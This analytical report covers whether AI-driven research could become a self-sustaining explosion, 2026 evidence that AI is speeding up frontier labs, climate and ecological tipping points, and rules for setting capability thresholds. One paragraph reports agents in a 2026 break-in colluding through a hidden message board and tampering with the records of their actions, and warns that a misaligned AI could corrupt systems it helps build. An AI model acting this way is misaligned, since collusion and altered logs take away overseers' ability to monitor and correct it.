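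Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that σ = 1 is another threshold, below which research effort has a ceiling however much labour a company adds to a fixed amount of compute. Suppose effort is the harmonic mean of labour and compute (σ = 0.5), and both start at 1. Ten times as much labour raises effort to 1.8, and unlimited labour raises it only to 2. If effort is the geometric mean (σ = 1), ten times as much labour raises it to 3.2, and there is no ceiling. With σ below 1, a software explosion could happen only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce one. That seems unlikely, since research fields have generally needed more and more people to keep up the same rate of progress.

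Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that companies can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, more efficient software makes both larger and the compute shortage remains. Chan and colleagues think the limited data rule out a software explosion in that case, but they do not know whether experiments have to grow this way. Allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, so the critical value is well inside the range.

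Tasks that only people can do also limit the speed of research. If AI does a share a of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes 1/(1 − a) times as fast, which is the chain-reaction formula again. Automating 90% of the work makes research ten times faster, and better AI can't raise that figure until it takes over some of the remaining 10%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines this limit with the effect of efficiency. Research capacity grows only as fast as the slower of two things: the growth in available compute from efficiency gains, and the rise in the human-task limit as the share of human-only tasks shrinks. To reach the critical value, the slower rate, discounted for duplicated work, has to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. A company could therefore make its AI more efficient very quickly and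 still stay below the critical value because the last human tasks were disappearing slowly.

Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that progress can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the time for each cycle of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it stays at three months, there are four cycles a year. Each could bring a bigger improvement than the last, making growth faster than exponential, but progress by any given date stays finite. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could allow a company to train a model ten times larger in a third of the time.

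In a July note on these limits, METR researchers (2026) wrote that the evidence for any one of them was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Of the links in the loop, they were least certain about how much an increase in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is close to the quantity that determines whether the loop is above or below its critical value.

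### What the 2026 evidence measures

Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research by the pace of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

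In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

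METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. The main public finding is that an internal index combining many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

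On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that a day earlier, the company had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about the direction of the research and the documentation was about a single model. Acting on expectations also makes sense when the best estimate is 1.9 and the interval extends well to both sides of two, since a company that waited for proof of a doubled pace might get it only long after the pace had doubled.

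Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes a report in which the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. On November 29, however, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI may have become more useful in the weeks between, or it may be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. His remark isn't enough to tell which, and the measured index is better evidence.

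Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much the next improvement in AI will add to research with the chips held fixed, and none of this evidence measures that. A doubled pace shows that AI is already adding a lot, but a single measurement can't show whether the loop will continue. For example, a chain reaction with k = 0.5 has a total of 2 when it has run its course. A reaction with k = 1 also has a total of 2 one round after it starts, but it then goes on to 3, 4 and beyond. Two or more measurements could distinguish these cases if capability rose between them and compute did not. Anthropic's compute has been growing throughout, so its measurements don't meet that condition.

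Cotra estimates one link in the loop, the increase in labour needed to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra reasons that if part of this progress comes from larger training runs, whose growth has not sped up, software progress has to more than double. If half of progress came from compute, for example, software progress would have to triple. And if experiments matter as much as labour, tripling research output takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get used up faster, so Cotra arrives at roughly ten times the labour. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. The harmonic-mean example above could not produce this result, because it allows effort to double at most.

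Davidson (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. More labour has roughly doubled the pace without faster growth in compute, which counts against the strictest views of the compute bottleneck. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that takes hold a little later, which was always the most plausible kind. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, and writes that it could still go either way. Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), stressing that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Without that analysis, Davidson's caution seems better supported.

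The closest thing to a direct estimate is a July paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Chan and colleagues cite it for the judgement that productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion but newer systems were probably approaching it. Two of its authors work at METR, and in a July note they call the paper's numerical estimates very loose and a first draft. Better estimates would require knowing how AI companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, which the companies mostly keep private.

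### Why faster progress is not yet more harm

If the pace of progress doubles, a model that would have arrived in two years arrives in one. Its abilities and the harm it can do are the same either way, unless the harm also depends on the date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats the pace of progress and the risk of harm separately. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anterola and colleagues define their threshold for AI research by the rate of progress because automated research has no single route to harm, though it could worsen several other dangers, including loss of control over AI and the concentration of power.

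The date a dangerous ability arrives matters mainly because defenders need time to prepare. Suppose the ability would arrive in 18 months at the present pace of AI progress, and defenders need 12 months to get ready. If the pace rises by 40%, the ability arrives after about 13 months, and defenders are still ready in time. If the pace doubles, it arrives after nine months, and people are exposed for three. At ten times the pace, they are exposed for more than ten months. The critical pace in this example is 1.5 times the present one, well below what an intelligence explosion would need. Above that pace, the period of exposure grows gradually from zero.

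Defences are less affected when AI can speed them up as much as the threat. Chan and colleagues contrast computer security, where AI can speed up both attack and defence, with biology. AI might speed up the design of a virus and of a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person after another. Even in computer security, the slow patching of autumn 2026 suggests that defenders will not always keep up.

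Faster AI progress can also make a gradual damage function look like a sudden jump. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a company that tests its models every three months sees less than one doubling between tests. At ten times that pace, it would see about eight. The wide fragility curve, with β = 0.6, rises from 10% to 90% in little more than two doublings, so the whole rise could fall between two tests. The company could avoid this by testing after a fixed amount of progress instead of a fixed time.

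Automated research might also change the damage function itself, because the same level of capability does more harm if nobody can check how people or other AI systems are using it. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose both the chance and the expertise to notice mistakes, and that a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers did not intend) could corrupt the systems it helps to build. In the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

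Physical constraints would still delay some harms. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI far beyond human ability would need time to run experiments and obtain specialised materials, and that it might surpass people in a few fields long before it did so in general. A cyberattack could begin on the day the model was ready, but a new weapon that needs laboratory work would take longer.

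## What climate science and ecology found about tipping points

The climate also has self-reinforcing loops. When warming melts sea ice, the darker water underneath absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) cites observations that 1°C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, which adds another 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming. With k between 0.3 and 0.5, the chain-reaction formula gives a total of 1.4 to 2°C, and the warming then stops. A tipping point requires a k of at least 1, because it is a level beyond which a system's own feedbacks carry it into a different state. Researchers have looked for tipping points in ice sheets, ocean currents, forests and lakes, and economists have tried to estimate what crossing them would cost.

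### A quadratic curve and its critics

The most influential damage function in climate economics comes from DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. In the 2018 version, the share of world output lost at T degrees of warming is

D = 0.00227 × T²

In the DICE economic model, doubling the warming quadruples the predicted loss. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) shows that nearly every revision of DICE lowered the predicted damage. At 3°C of warming, the 2008 formula gives a loss of 2.5% and the 2018 formula gives 2.0%.

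The economist Martin Weitzman thought a quadratic curve understated the danger of extreme warming. He proposed a formula with an extra term that hardly matters at first and later dominates:

D = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

| Warming | Loss in DICE (2018) | Loss on Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3°C | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 8.2% | 50% |

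The two curves match at 1.5°C, which is close to today's warming, but at 6°C Weitzman's gives a loss of 50% of output and Nordhaus's gives 8%. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 6°C, so Weitzman's figure is as much an assumption as Nordhaus's, and the losses so far cannot show which is closer.

Keen and colleagues accuse Nordhaus of leaving out tipping points because he misread the science. The DICE manual cites a 2008 survey by the climate scientist Tim Lenton and others to justify the quadratic curve. Nordhaus took the survey to mean that no critical tipping point had a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached 3°C. But Lenton's group had put the thresholds for Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet between 0.5 and 2°C. The 300 years was how long Greenland's ice would take to melt completely, and that melting could become unavoidable this century. Lenton is one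 of Keen's co-authors, so their account of what the survey meant is hard to dispute.

An earlier version of DICE did account for catastrophe. Kopp, Shwom and colleagues (2016), in *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks*, explain that it counted what people would pay to avoid losing a quarter of world income, and that this made up about two thirds of all the damage in the model. The probabilities came from a survey Nordhaus published in 1994, in which he asked experts how likely such a loss would be if the world warmed by 3°C by 2090. Natural scientists put the chance at 12% on average, and economists from outside the environmental field put it at 0.4%. Nordhaus did not ask how the warming would cause the loss.

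Averaging makes an all-or-nothing disaster of this kind look like a gradual loss, as it does with nation-scale cyberattacks. According to Keen and colleagues, Nordhaus assigned the disaster a probability of 0.6% at 3°C of warming and 3.4% at 6°C, so the expected loss from it rises gently, from 0.15% of income to 0.85%.

### Tipping points inside the models

*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) models a climate that changes irreversibly at some unknown temperature. An earlier draft, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2011), describes four such changes. One doubles the eventual warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide, and another makes damage grow with the cube of temperature instead of the square.

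The policymaker in the model learns that temperatures the world has already reached are safe, so only further warming carries a risk of tipping. If h is the chance of crossing the threshold in the next period, the expected value of the future is

(1 − h) × V₀ + h × V₁

V₀ is the value of the future if the climate has not tipped, and V₁ is the value if it has. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide raises h and may also do more harm in a climate that has already tipped. The best carbon tax has to cover both effects.

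In the base cases of the 2012 working paper version of *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the possibility of tipping raises today's best carbon tax by around 40%. The 2011 draft reported that the cost of emitting a tonne could rise by 50%. The published abstract gives no percentage, but reports that tipping possibilities raise the tax more strongly over time and lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) found that today's tax nearly doubles when several tipping points interact.

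Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, thought that much of the research on the economics of tipping points treated the physics too crudely, citing Lemoine and Traeger's instant jump in the climate's sensitivity as an example. They found 52 papers, of which 21 represented the physical process at least in simplified form. From this work they rebuilt eight tipping points in a single model and ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Their main measure was the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

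| Tipping point | Change in the expected social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane escaping from the seabed | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Death of the Amazon rainforest | +0.1% |
| Slower Atlantic overturning circulation | −1.4% |
| Loss of reflective ice and snow | −1.7% |
| All eight together | +24.5% (from $52 to $65) |

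Two of the eight tipping points lower the cost. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north, so a slowdown reduces harmful warming in parts of Europe. The loss of ice and snow speeds up warming at first, but the effect weakens as less ice remains to melt.

When Dietz and colleagues varied all their assumptions together, tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by 42.8% on average and at least doubled it in about a tenth of the runs. Tipping points also made future consumption harder to predict, increasing the relative spread of possible levels in 2050 by 79%.

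The added damage from tipping points rises slowly with temperature, from about 1% of consumption at 3°C to 1.4% at 6°C. This is partly because permafrost thaws gradually, and an ice sheet that starts to disintegrate suddenly still raises the sea slowly. But Dietz and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to the pooled results of many model runs, and a quadratic cannot show a jump even if individual runs contain one. The curve is therefore weak evidence against a jump in damage.

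Keen and others criticised the estimate in a letter to the journal. Dietz and colleagues replied that the modelling is informative even if the estimates are "a probable lower bound". There are good reasons to think the estimates are too low. For the loss of the Amazon, the model counts only the damage from the carbon released, equal to about five years of current emissions, and leaves out the loss of species. It also omits 12 of the 56 possible interactions between tipping points. The largest item, seabed methane, is also the least certain, and using other published scenarios for it gives a total increase of anywhere from 4.1% to 49.2%. The result also depends on how warming is assumed to affect the economy. If it slows economic growth instead of reducing income year by year, the social cost of carbon reaches thousands of dollars and tipping points raise it by 87%.

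Keen and colleagues cite another study in which tipping points raise the cost more than eightfold. Estimates of the increase therefore range from 24.5% to more than eightfold, and economists have not established how much tipping points matter. The 24.5% figure is best read as a minimum for the eight processes as modelled.

### Sudden commitment and slow arrival

A system can abruptly become committed to a change that takes centuries to happen. Kopp, Shwom and colleagues illustrate this with sea level. If the world warms by 2.8°C, the sea will eventually rise by about 6.4 metres, but only about 0.6 metres of that will have happened by 2100. The committed rise could jump sharply at a certain temperature even if the sea itself rose smoothly over time.

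The delay gives people time to adapt. Kopp and colleagues argue that if several metres of sea-level rise took millennia, societies might adjust at very little cost. The delay also leaves a chance to stop the change by cooling the planet soon enough, although some systems keep changing after the original cause has gone. Sea ice, the atmosphere and the surface of the ocean respond within about a decade, which leaves much less time.

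A physical tipping point also need not cause an economic shock. Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer listed events such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet as possible triggers of a global depression, but they did not explain how such events would cause one. Kopp and colleagues point out that gradual warming could equally cause a shock, without any tipping point. The size of the feared shock was also vague. Nordhaus called a 25% fall in world income the equivalent of the Great Depression, but total output in the 67 countries with records fell by only 10% between 1929 and 1932.

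### The dispute over the phrase

In 2016 Kopp's group wanted to reserve "tipping point" for changes that arrive soon after the system commits to them. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the phrase does more harm than good. The phrase suggests a precise threshold, but a recent review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation between 1.4 and 8°C of warming. In at least some climate models, the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions, so there may be no single critical temperature.

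They also worry that people mistake policy targets for thresholds in nature. Governments chose the 1.5°C goal largely because of expected economic harm and the need to protect vulnerable places, but news reports and even scientific papers refer to "the 1.5°C tipping point". Someone who believes this may give up once the world passes 1.5°C, or stop trusting scientists if nothing dramatic happens.

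Lenton told the news site Grist that tipping points "are real and are well established" and that readers of the paper could wrongly conclude that they don't exist. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risk. In a 2026 review, Abrams and colleagues, including Lenton, answer the complaint about vagueness with a stricter definition. A change counts as tipping only if it has self-reinforcing feedbacks, a threshold and enough persistence to make it hard to reverse. They accept that the threshold is seldom a single point. The Amazon's stability depends on temperature, rainfall, the severity of the dry season and deforestation, so the critical temperature shifts as people clear the forest.

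In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) distinguish tipping from crossing a threshold. A slow system may tip long after it crosses the threshold, or not tip at all if conditions improve quickly. A system can also tip without crossing the threshold if conditions change too fast or a random fluctuation pushes it into a new state. They would call a change tipping only if the system responds out of proportion to the outside pressure and stays in its new state, and if researchers can identify the feedback responsible. Their test correctly separated tipping from non-tipping runs in simulations of the Atlantic circulation, but they warn that a poor model of the proportional response could produce both false positives and false negatives.

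The evidence gives little support to Lenton's view that the phrase "tipping point" persuades people. Kopp and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading about tipping points rather than steady warming made no significant difference to how controllable people thought climate change was. In *An Up-HILL Battle* (2026), Macneill, Martin and colleagues at Britain's Met Office found no evidence that talk of tipping points makes people see more risk or take more action, and reported that it confuses government policy staff.

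The two sides disagree much less about the physics. Kopp and colleagues accept that an ice sheet could pass a point of no return and that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would be grave. They would rather call such events "potential surprises" and describe each one's speed, reversibility and feedbacks separately. That seems sensible, since a damage function depends more on those details than on whether the event counts as a tipping point.

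### Ecosystems with and without thresholds

Ecologists can look for thresholds more directly, because they can apply pressure to a small piece of nature and measure the response. Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) combined 36 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities. They rarely found a threshold. Effects mostly grew larger and more variable as pressure increased.

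Other ecologists replied that such data could miss real thresholds. Even in Hillebrand and colleagues' own simulations, a small amount of random variation was enough to hide a threshold they had built in. Pooling data from places with different thresholds also hides them, as it did with the firms' losses. An experiment can also apply too little pressure to reach the threshold, or end before a slow change shows.

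The study is therefore good evidence that managers usually can't identify a safe limit from field data, much as toxicologists can't identify a safe dose from animal tests. It is much weaker evidence that a particular ecosystem has no threshold.

Shallow lakes are among the best-documented ecosystems that change abruptly at a threshold. Abrams and colleagues describe how extra nutrients make algae bloom and cloud the water, which kills the bottom plants that had held the mud in place. Dead algae enrich the mud, and low oxygen makes it release phosphorus, which feeds more algae. The fish population also shifts towards species that eat the tiny animals that graze on algae. These processes strengthen one another, so the lake stays murky.

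A simple model that ecologists use includes only the release of phosphorus from the mud:

change in P per year = a − 0.52 P + P² / (1 + P²)

P is the phosphorus in the water and a is the amount flowing in from the land each year, both in arbitrary units. The middle term is the phosphorus the lake loses, at a rate chosen to make the example clear. The last term is the release from the mud, and it rises steeply once P is large enough. The table shows what happens as the inflow slowly increases.

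| Inflow a | Phosphorus in the water | Time for a disturbance to shrink by 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 years |
| 0.050 | 0.13 | 3.6 years |
| 0.070 | 0.24 | 10 years |
| 0.074 | Climbs to 1.44 | – |

When the inflow of phosphorus rises from 0.070 to 0.074, the lake's clear state disappears and the phosphorus in the water climbs to six times its previous level. Returning the inflow to 0.070 doesn't clear the water, because the mud now releases enough phosphorus to keep it murky. The inflow has to fall below 0.020, about a quarter of the level at which the lake turned murky. A researcher who compared lakes with inflows of 0 and 0.050 would have seen only a modest difference in phosphorus.

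### Warning signs before a shift

The last column of the table suggests an early warning sign. As the lake approaches its tipping point, it takes longer to recover from a disturbance, such as a storm that washes in extra phosphorus. Scientists call this critical slowing down. They can look for it without knowing the threshold, because it should appear in ordinary measurements as wider swings and a closer resemblance between each reading and the one before.

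Looking for early warning signals has worked in some cases. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues (2008) found slowing in the records leading up to eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) tested the idea by adding predatory fish to a lake over three years and comparing it with a neighbouring lake. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The lake experiment is the stronger evidence, because Dakos and colleagues chose records that they already knew ended in a shift, so they could not measure how often the signal appears when no shift follows.

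Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, warn that a system can lose resilience even if it has no tipping point, which can cause a false alarm. For example, without the last term in the lake formula, the lake has no tipping point. If a drought then cuts the rate at which it loses phosphorus from 0.52 to 0.10, a disturbance takes 10 years to shrink by 63%, about as long as in the lake on the brink of tipping. Rietkerk and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether a tipping point exists before they interpret slower recovery as a sign that it is near.

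The signals can also fail to appear in time. Kopp, Shwom and colleagues explain that a system that changes as soon as it crosses its threshold gives no warning if the pressure on it rises quickly. A very slow system, such as an ice sheet, may fluctuate too slowly for anyone to detect the signal before the change is inevitable. Early warnings are most useful for systems that fluctuate quickly but take a long time to change state.

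### What carries over to AI

The comparison of Nordhaus's and Weitzman's curves applies directly to AI. Two damage curves can fit all the losses from today's models and still predict vastly different losses from much more capable ones. More data about present harm will narrow that gap only if the curves already differ at present levels of capability.

The distinction between becoming committed to harm and the harm arriving also applies to AI. Releasing an open-weight model is a sudden commitment too, though the harm arrives within months instead of centuries. A release is also harder to undo than warming, because governments can in principle bring temperatures back down, but nobody can recall every copy of a model.

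Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues' warning about the 1.5°C target applies equally to capability thresholds. If the public believes catastrophe begins at a company's threshold and a model crosses it without causing a disaster, people will be less likely to believe the next warning, even if the threshold was a sensible place to require stronger safeguards.

Other parts of the comparison fail. Oceanographers can simulate the Atlantic circulation with physical equations, and sediments show that it has slowed and collapsed before, within the past 30,000 years. AI researchers have neither comparable equations for how criminals will use a new model nor earlier episodes to check their predictions against.

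AI misuse also involves adversaries, who look for the weakest network to attack. People move the Amazon's threshold by clearing the forest, much as defenders move a network's by repairing it, but nobody is trying to find the Amazon's threshold and push the forest past it.

Early-warning statistics are unlikely to work for AI harm, because they need many observations while conditions change slowly. With only 12 readings, chance alone can produce a correlation as large as 0.57 in either direction between successive readings that are unrelated, compared with about 0.06 with 1,000 readings. Japan's monthly breach reports supply 12 readings a year, and at the current pace the time horizons of leading models grow about tenfold each year. By the time a trend in the fluctuations became clear, attackers would be using very different models.

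AI researchers have one advantage over climate scientists, who have only one Earth and cannot warm it by 6°C as an experiment. A developer can repeat a simulated attack hundreds of times, with weaker and stronger models, before anyone is harmed.

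## Choosing rules when the threshold's location is unknown

A company that has run its models through simulated attacks still has to decide where to stop, or where to add safeguards, without knowing where real harm would jump. Suppose its analysts are sure that harm is a pure step. Below some level of capability a model does no damage, and above it the damage is $100 million. Their best estimate puts the step at 10 on some capability scale, give or take 2, and their uncertainty follows a normal distribution. The expected harm at capability c is the loss multiplied by the chance that the step lies at or below c:

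expected harm = $100 million × Φ( (c − 10) / 2 )

This gives $16 million at a capability of 8, $50 million at 10 and $84 million at 12. The analysts believe that damage jumps at a threshold, but their damage function is a smooth curve because they don't know where the threshold is. A levee with an unknown breaking point has a wide fragility curve for the same reason.

Each safe release changes the estimate of where the step lies. Before any release, the chance that the step lay between 10 and 12 was 34%. If a model at 10 does no harm, the step must lie higher, and that chance rises to 68%. A company would therefore be wrong to take its safe record as a sign that the next model will be safe too.

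The analysts' certainty that a step exists matters a great deal here. Lemoine and Traeger, whose climate model also has a threshold at an unknown place, treat any probability assigned to levels nobody will reach as the chance that there is no tipping point. If the analysts had given even odds that a step existed, passing 10 safely would leave a 23% chance of hitting one by 12, and passing 12 safely only a 12% chance of hitting one by 14. Two people who start with different odds that a step exists can therefore reasonably disagree, after the same harmless release, about whether the next one is more dangerous.

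### Separate breaking points and a shared one

The same expected harm can come from many separate losses or from a single large one, as the example of firms sharing one piece of software showed. Suppose 100 firms would each lose $1 million in a successful attack. In the first case, each firm runs its own systems, and the firms' breaking points are distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. In the second, all the firms depend on one supplier, whose breaking point is unknown and follows the same distribution.

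With separate systems, early losses warn the developer. About two firms have failed by a capability of 6, seven by 7 and 16 by 8. A developer who raises capability by one unit with each release, and stops once losses pass $10 million, will stop at 8 with a loss of about $16 million. The early failures also show roughly where the developer is on the curve, so a wrong estimate of the midpoint is easy to correct. With a shared supplier, the same developer sees no losses until a release causes a $100 million loss.

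At a capability of 8, an insurer insuring these firms needs about $16 million in premiums to cover the expected loss, whether the firms fail independently or share a supplier. To be 99% sure of paying every claim, it needs about $25 million in reserves if they fail independently, but the full $100 million if they share a supplier. Adding more independent firms helps because the total loss becomes more predictable relative to its size, but adding firms that use the same supplier only makes the disaster larger. A government setting aside money for emergencies also needs to know both the average loss and how losses cluster.

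### Four rules compared

The table shows four rules applied to the two cases, assuming one attack per firm. The shared supplier therefore faces all 100 attacks, and one successful attack on it brings down every firm.

| Rule | Separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 10, the best estimate | Loss of about $50 million | 50% chance of losing $100 million |
| Stop at 6.7, which leaves a safety margin | Loss of about $5 million | 5% chance of losing $100 million |
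| Tighten safeguards steadily, so that they block 90% of attacks at 10 | Loss of about $5 million at 10 | 50% chance of losing $100 million at 10 |
| Accept at most a 1% chance of losing $50 million or more | Stop at 9.4 | Stop at 5.3 |

A fixed line at the best estimate does badly in both cases. It would be an excellent rule if the analysts knew exactly where the supplier would break, because a company could safely go right up to that point. Since they don't, a company that stops at the estimate has roughly an even chance of having already passed the breaking point.

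Safeguards that tighten continuously suit harm that rises gradually. When systems are separate, the developer has to block 68% of attacks at a capability of 8, 90% at 10 and 94% at 12 to hold the loss at $5 million. Nobody has to decide where danger begins. The old radiation rule of keeping doses as low as is reasonably achievable worked similarly. But blocking 90% of attacks does almost nothing to protect the shared supplier, because about ten of the hundred still get through and one is enough to cause disaster. The developer would have to block about 99.9% to bring the chance of disaster down to 5%.

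How well a direct risk threshold works depends on how the company writes it. A limit of $5 million on expected harm puts the line at 6.7 in both cases, since expected harm is the same. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds in other industries more often consist of several pairs of probability and severity. A pair can distinguish the two cases. In the last row of the table, the developer may go to 9.4 when the firms fail separately but only to 5.3 when they fail together. This seems the best of the four in principle, though it requires the most from analysts, who need to estimate how likely extreme losses are.

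For now, the most practical choice is probably to set a line with a safety margin where one success could be catastrophic, and to tighten safeguards steadily where harm accumulates. A company can also do both, by strengthening protections from the start and setting a limit it will not cross.

### How wide a margin should be

The line at 6.7 is 3.3 units below the best estimate because the analysts want no more than a 5% chance of hitting the step. If better research halved their uncertainty, they could move the line up to 8.4 at the same risk. Studying where a threshold lies can therefore be valuable to a company that wants to release more capable models. However, the calculation depends on the "give or take 2" being accurate. If the true spread were 3, the line at 6.7 would carry a 14% chance of disaster.

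A margin also has to cover the progress that developers make before their safeguards are ready. If they test at regular intervals, the margin in doublings of capability should be at least

(months between tests + months to put safeguards in place) / doubling time in months

Suppose a company tests every three months and needs two months to install safeguards. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, if a model is just below the threshold at one test, horizons could grow by a factor of 2.6 (1.4 doublings) before safeguards are in place. According to the reanalysis of METR's data described earlier, the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for both requires a margin of about a factor of six. For example, a company that expected harm to jump at a horizon of 160 hours (a made-up figure, equal to about a month of full-time work) would have to act at about 27 hours,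 which is about the longest horizon METR has estimated for a public model. The allowance for error may have to grow, since Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Average progress poorly predicts the size of the next jump. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 2.4 times the time horizon of the model released two and a half months earlier, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would predict 1.6 times. A margin should therefore cover the largest jump a developer could plausibly make. Outsiders may underestimate that jump because they see only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a chart in which an unreleased Anthropic model from November scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

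If harm rises gradually, a smaller margin is enough, as the comparison with cliff-edge effects at nuclear plants suggested. A company that leaves a margin by stopping early also gives up whatever good the more capable model would have done. The case for a wide margin is strongest when the company has reason to expect a sudden jump in harm, for example because many organisations depend on a single piece of software.

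### Counting only what each new model adds

Many safety rules are based on how much risk a new model adds. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime. The estimated increase in risk depends heavily on what the company compares the model with.

Suppose a rule allows each model to cause at most $5 million more expected harm than the model before it, and each release raises capability by a quarter of a unit. On the curve for separate systems, the steepest quarter-unit adds just under $5 million, so every release passes. But after 32 releases, capability has risen from 6 to 14 and losses have risen from about $2 million to $98 million.

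With a shared supplier, the same rule works somewhat better if analysts update their beliefs after each safe release. Each one rules out some possible locations for the breaking point, so the chance that the next quarter-unit increase in capability reaches it rises. That chance passes 5% at a capability of 8.5, and the company then has to stop. By then, though, the releases have together carried a 23% risk of disaster, even though each step looked acceptable.

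Competition makes the problem worse. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each compares its own with the other's latest, ten releases that each add $4 million in expected harm will raise it by $40 million. Each release is only a small step, so neither company has a reason under its own rule to consider the total.

Comparing a model with what is already available is a reasonable way to decide about a single release, because holding back a model prevents very little harm if anyone can download an equally capable one for free. But this comparison can't also limit total risk. For that, companies need a fixed baseline, such as the harm expected in a world without AI or with the models of a particular date. They also need some way to share responsibility for the total risk, which no company controls by itself.

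### Cooperation when the threshold is known

Economists have tested whether groups can cooperate to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but if the group bought too few, every player lost €15. Players first announced a nonbinding group target and a nonbinding personal pledge, then chose how many chips to buy.

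When the group needed exactly 150 chips, each of the ten players had a fair share of 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine contributed their share, the tenth would save €6 by contributing nothing but lose €15. Contributing therefore served both the player's own interest and the group's, provided that the players trusted one another to contribute.

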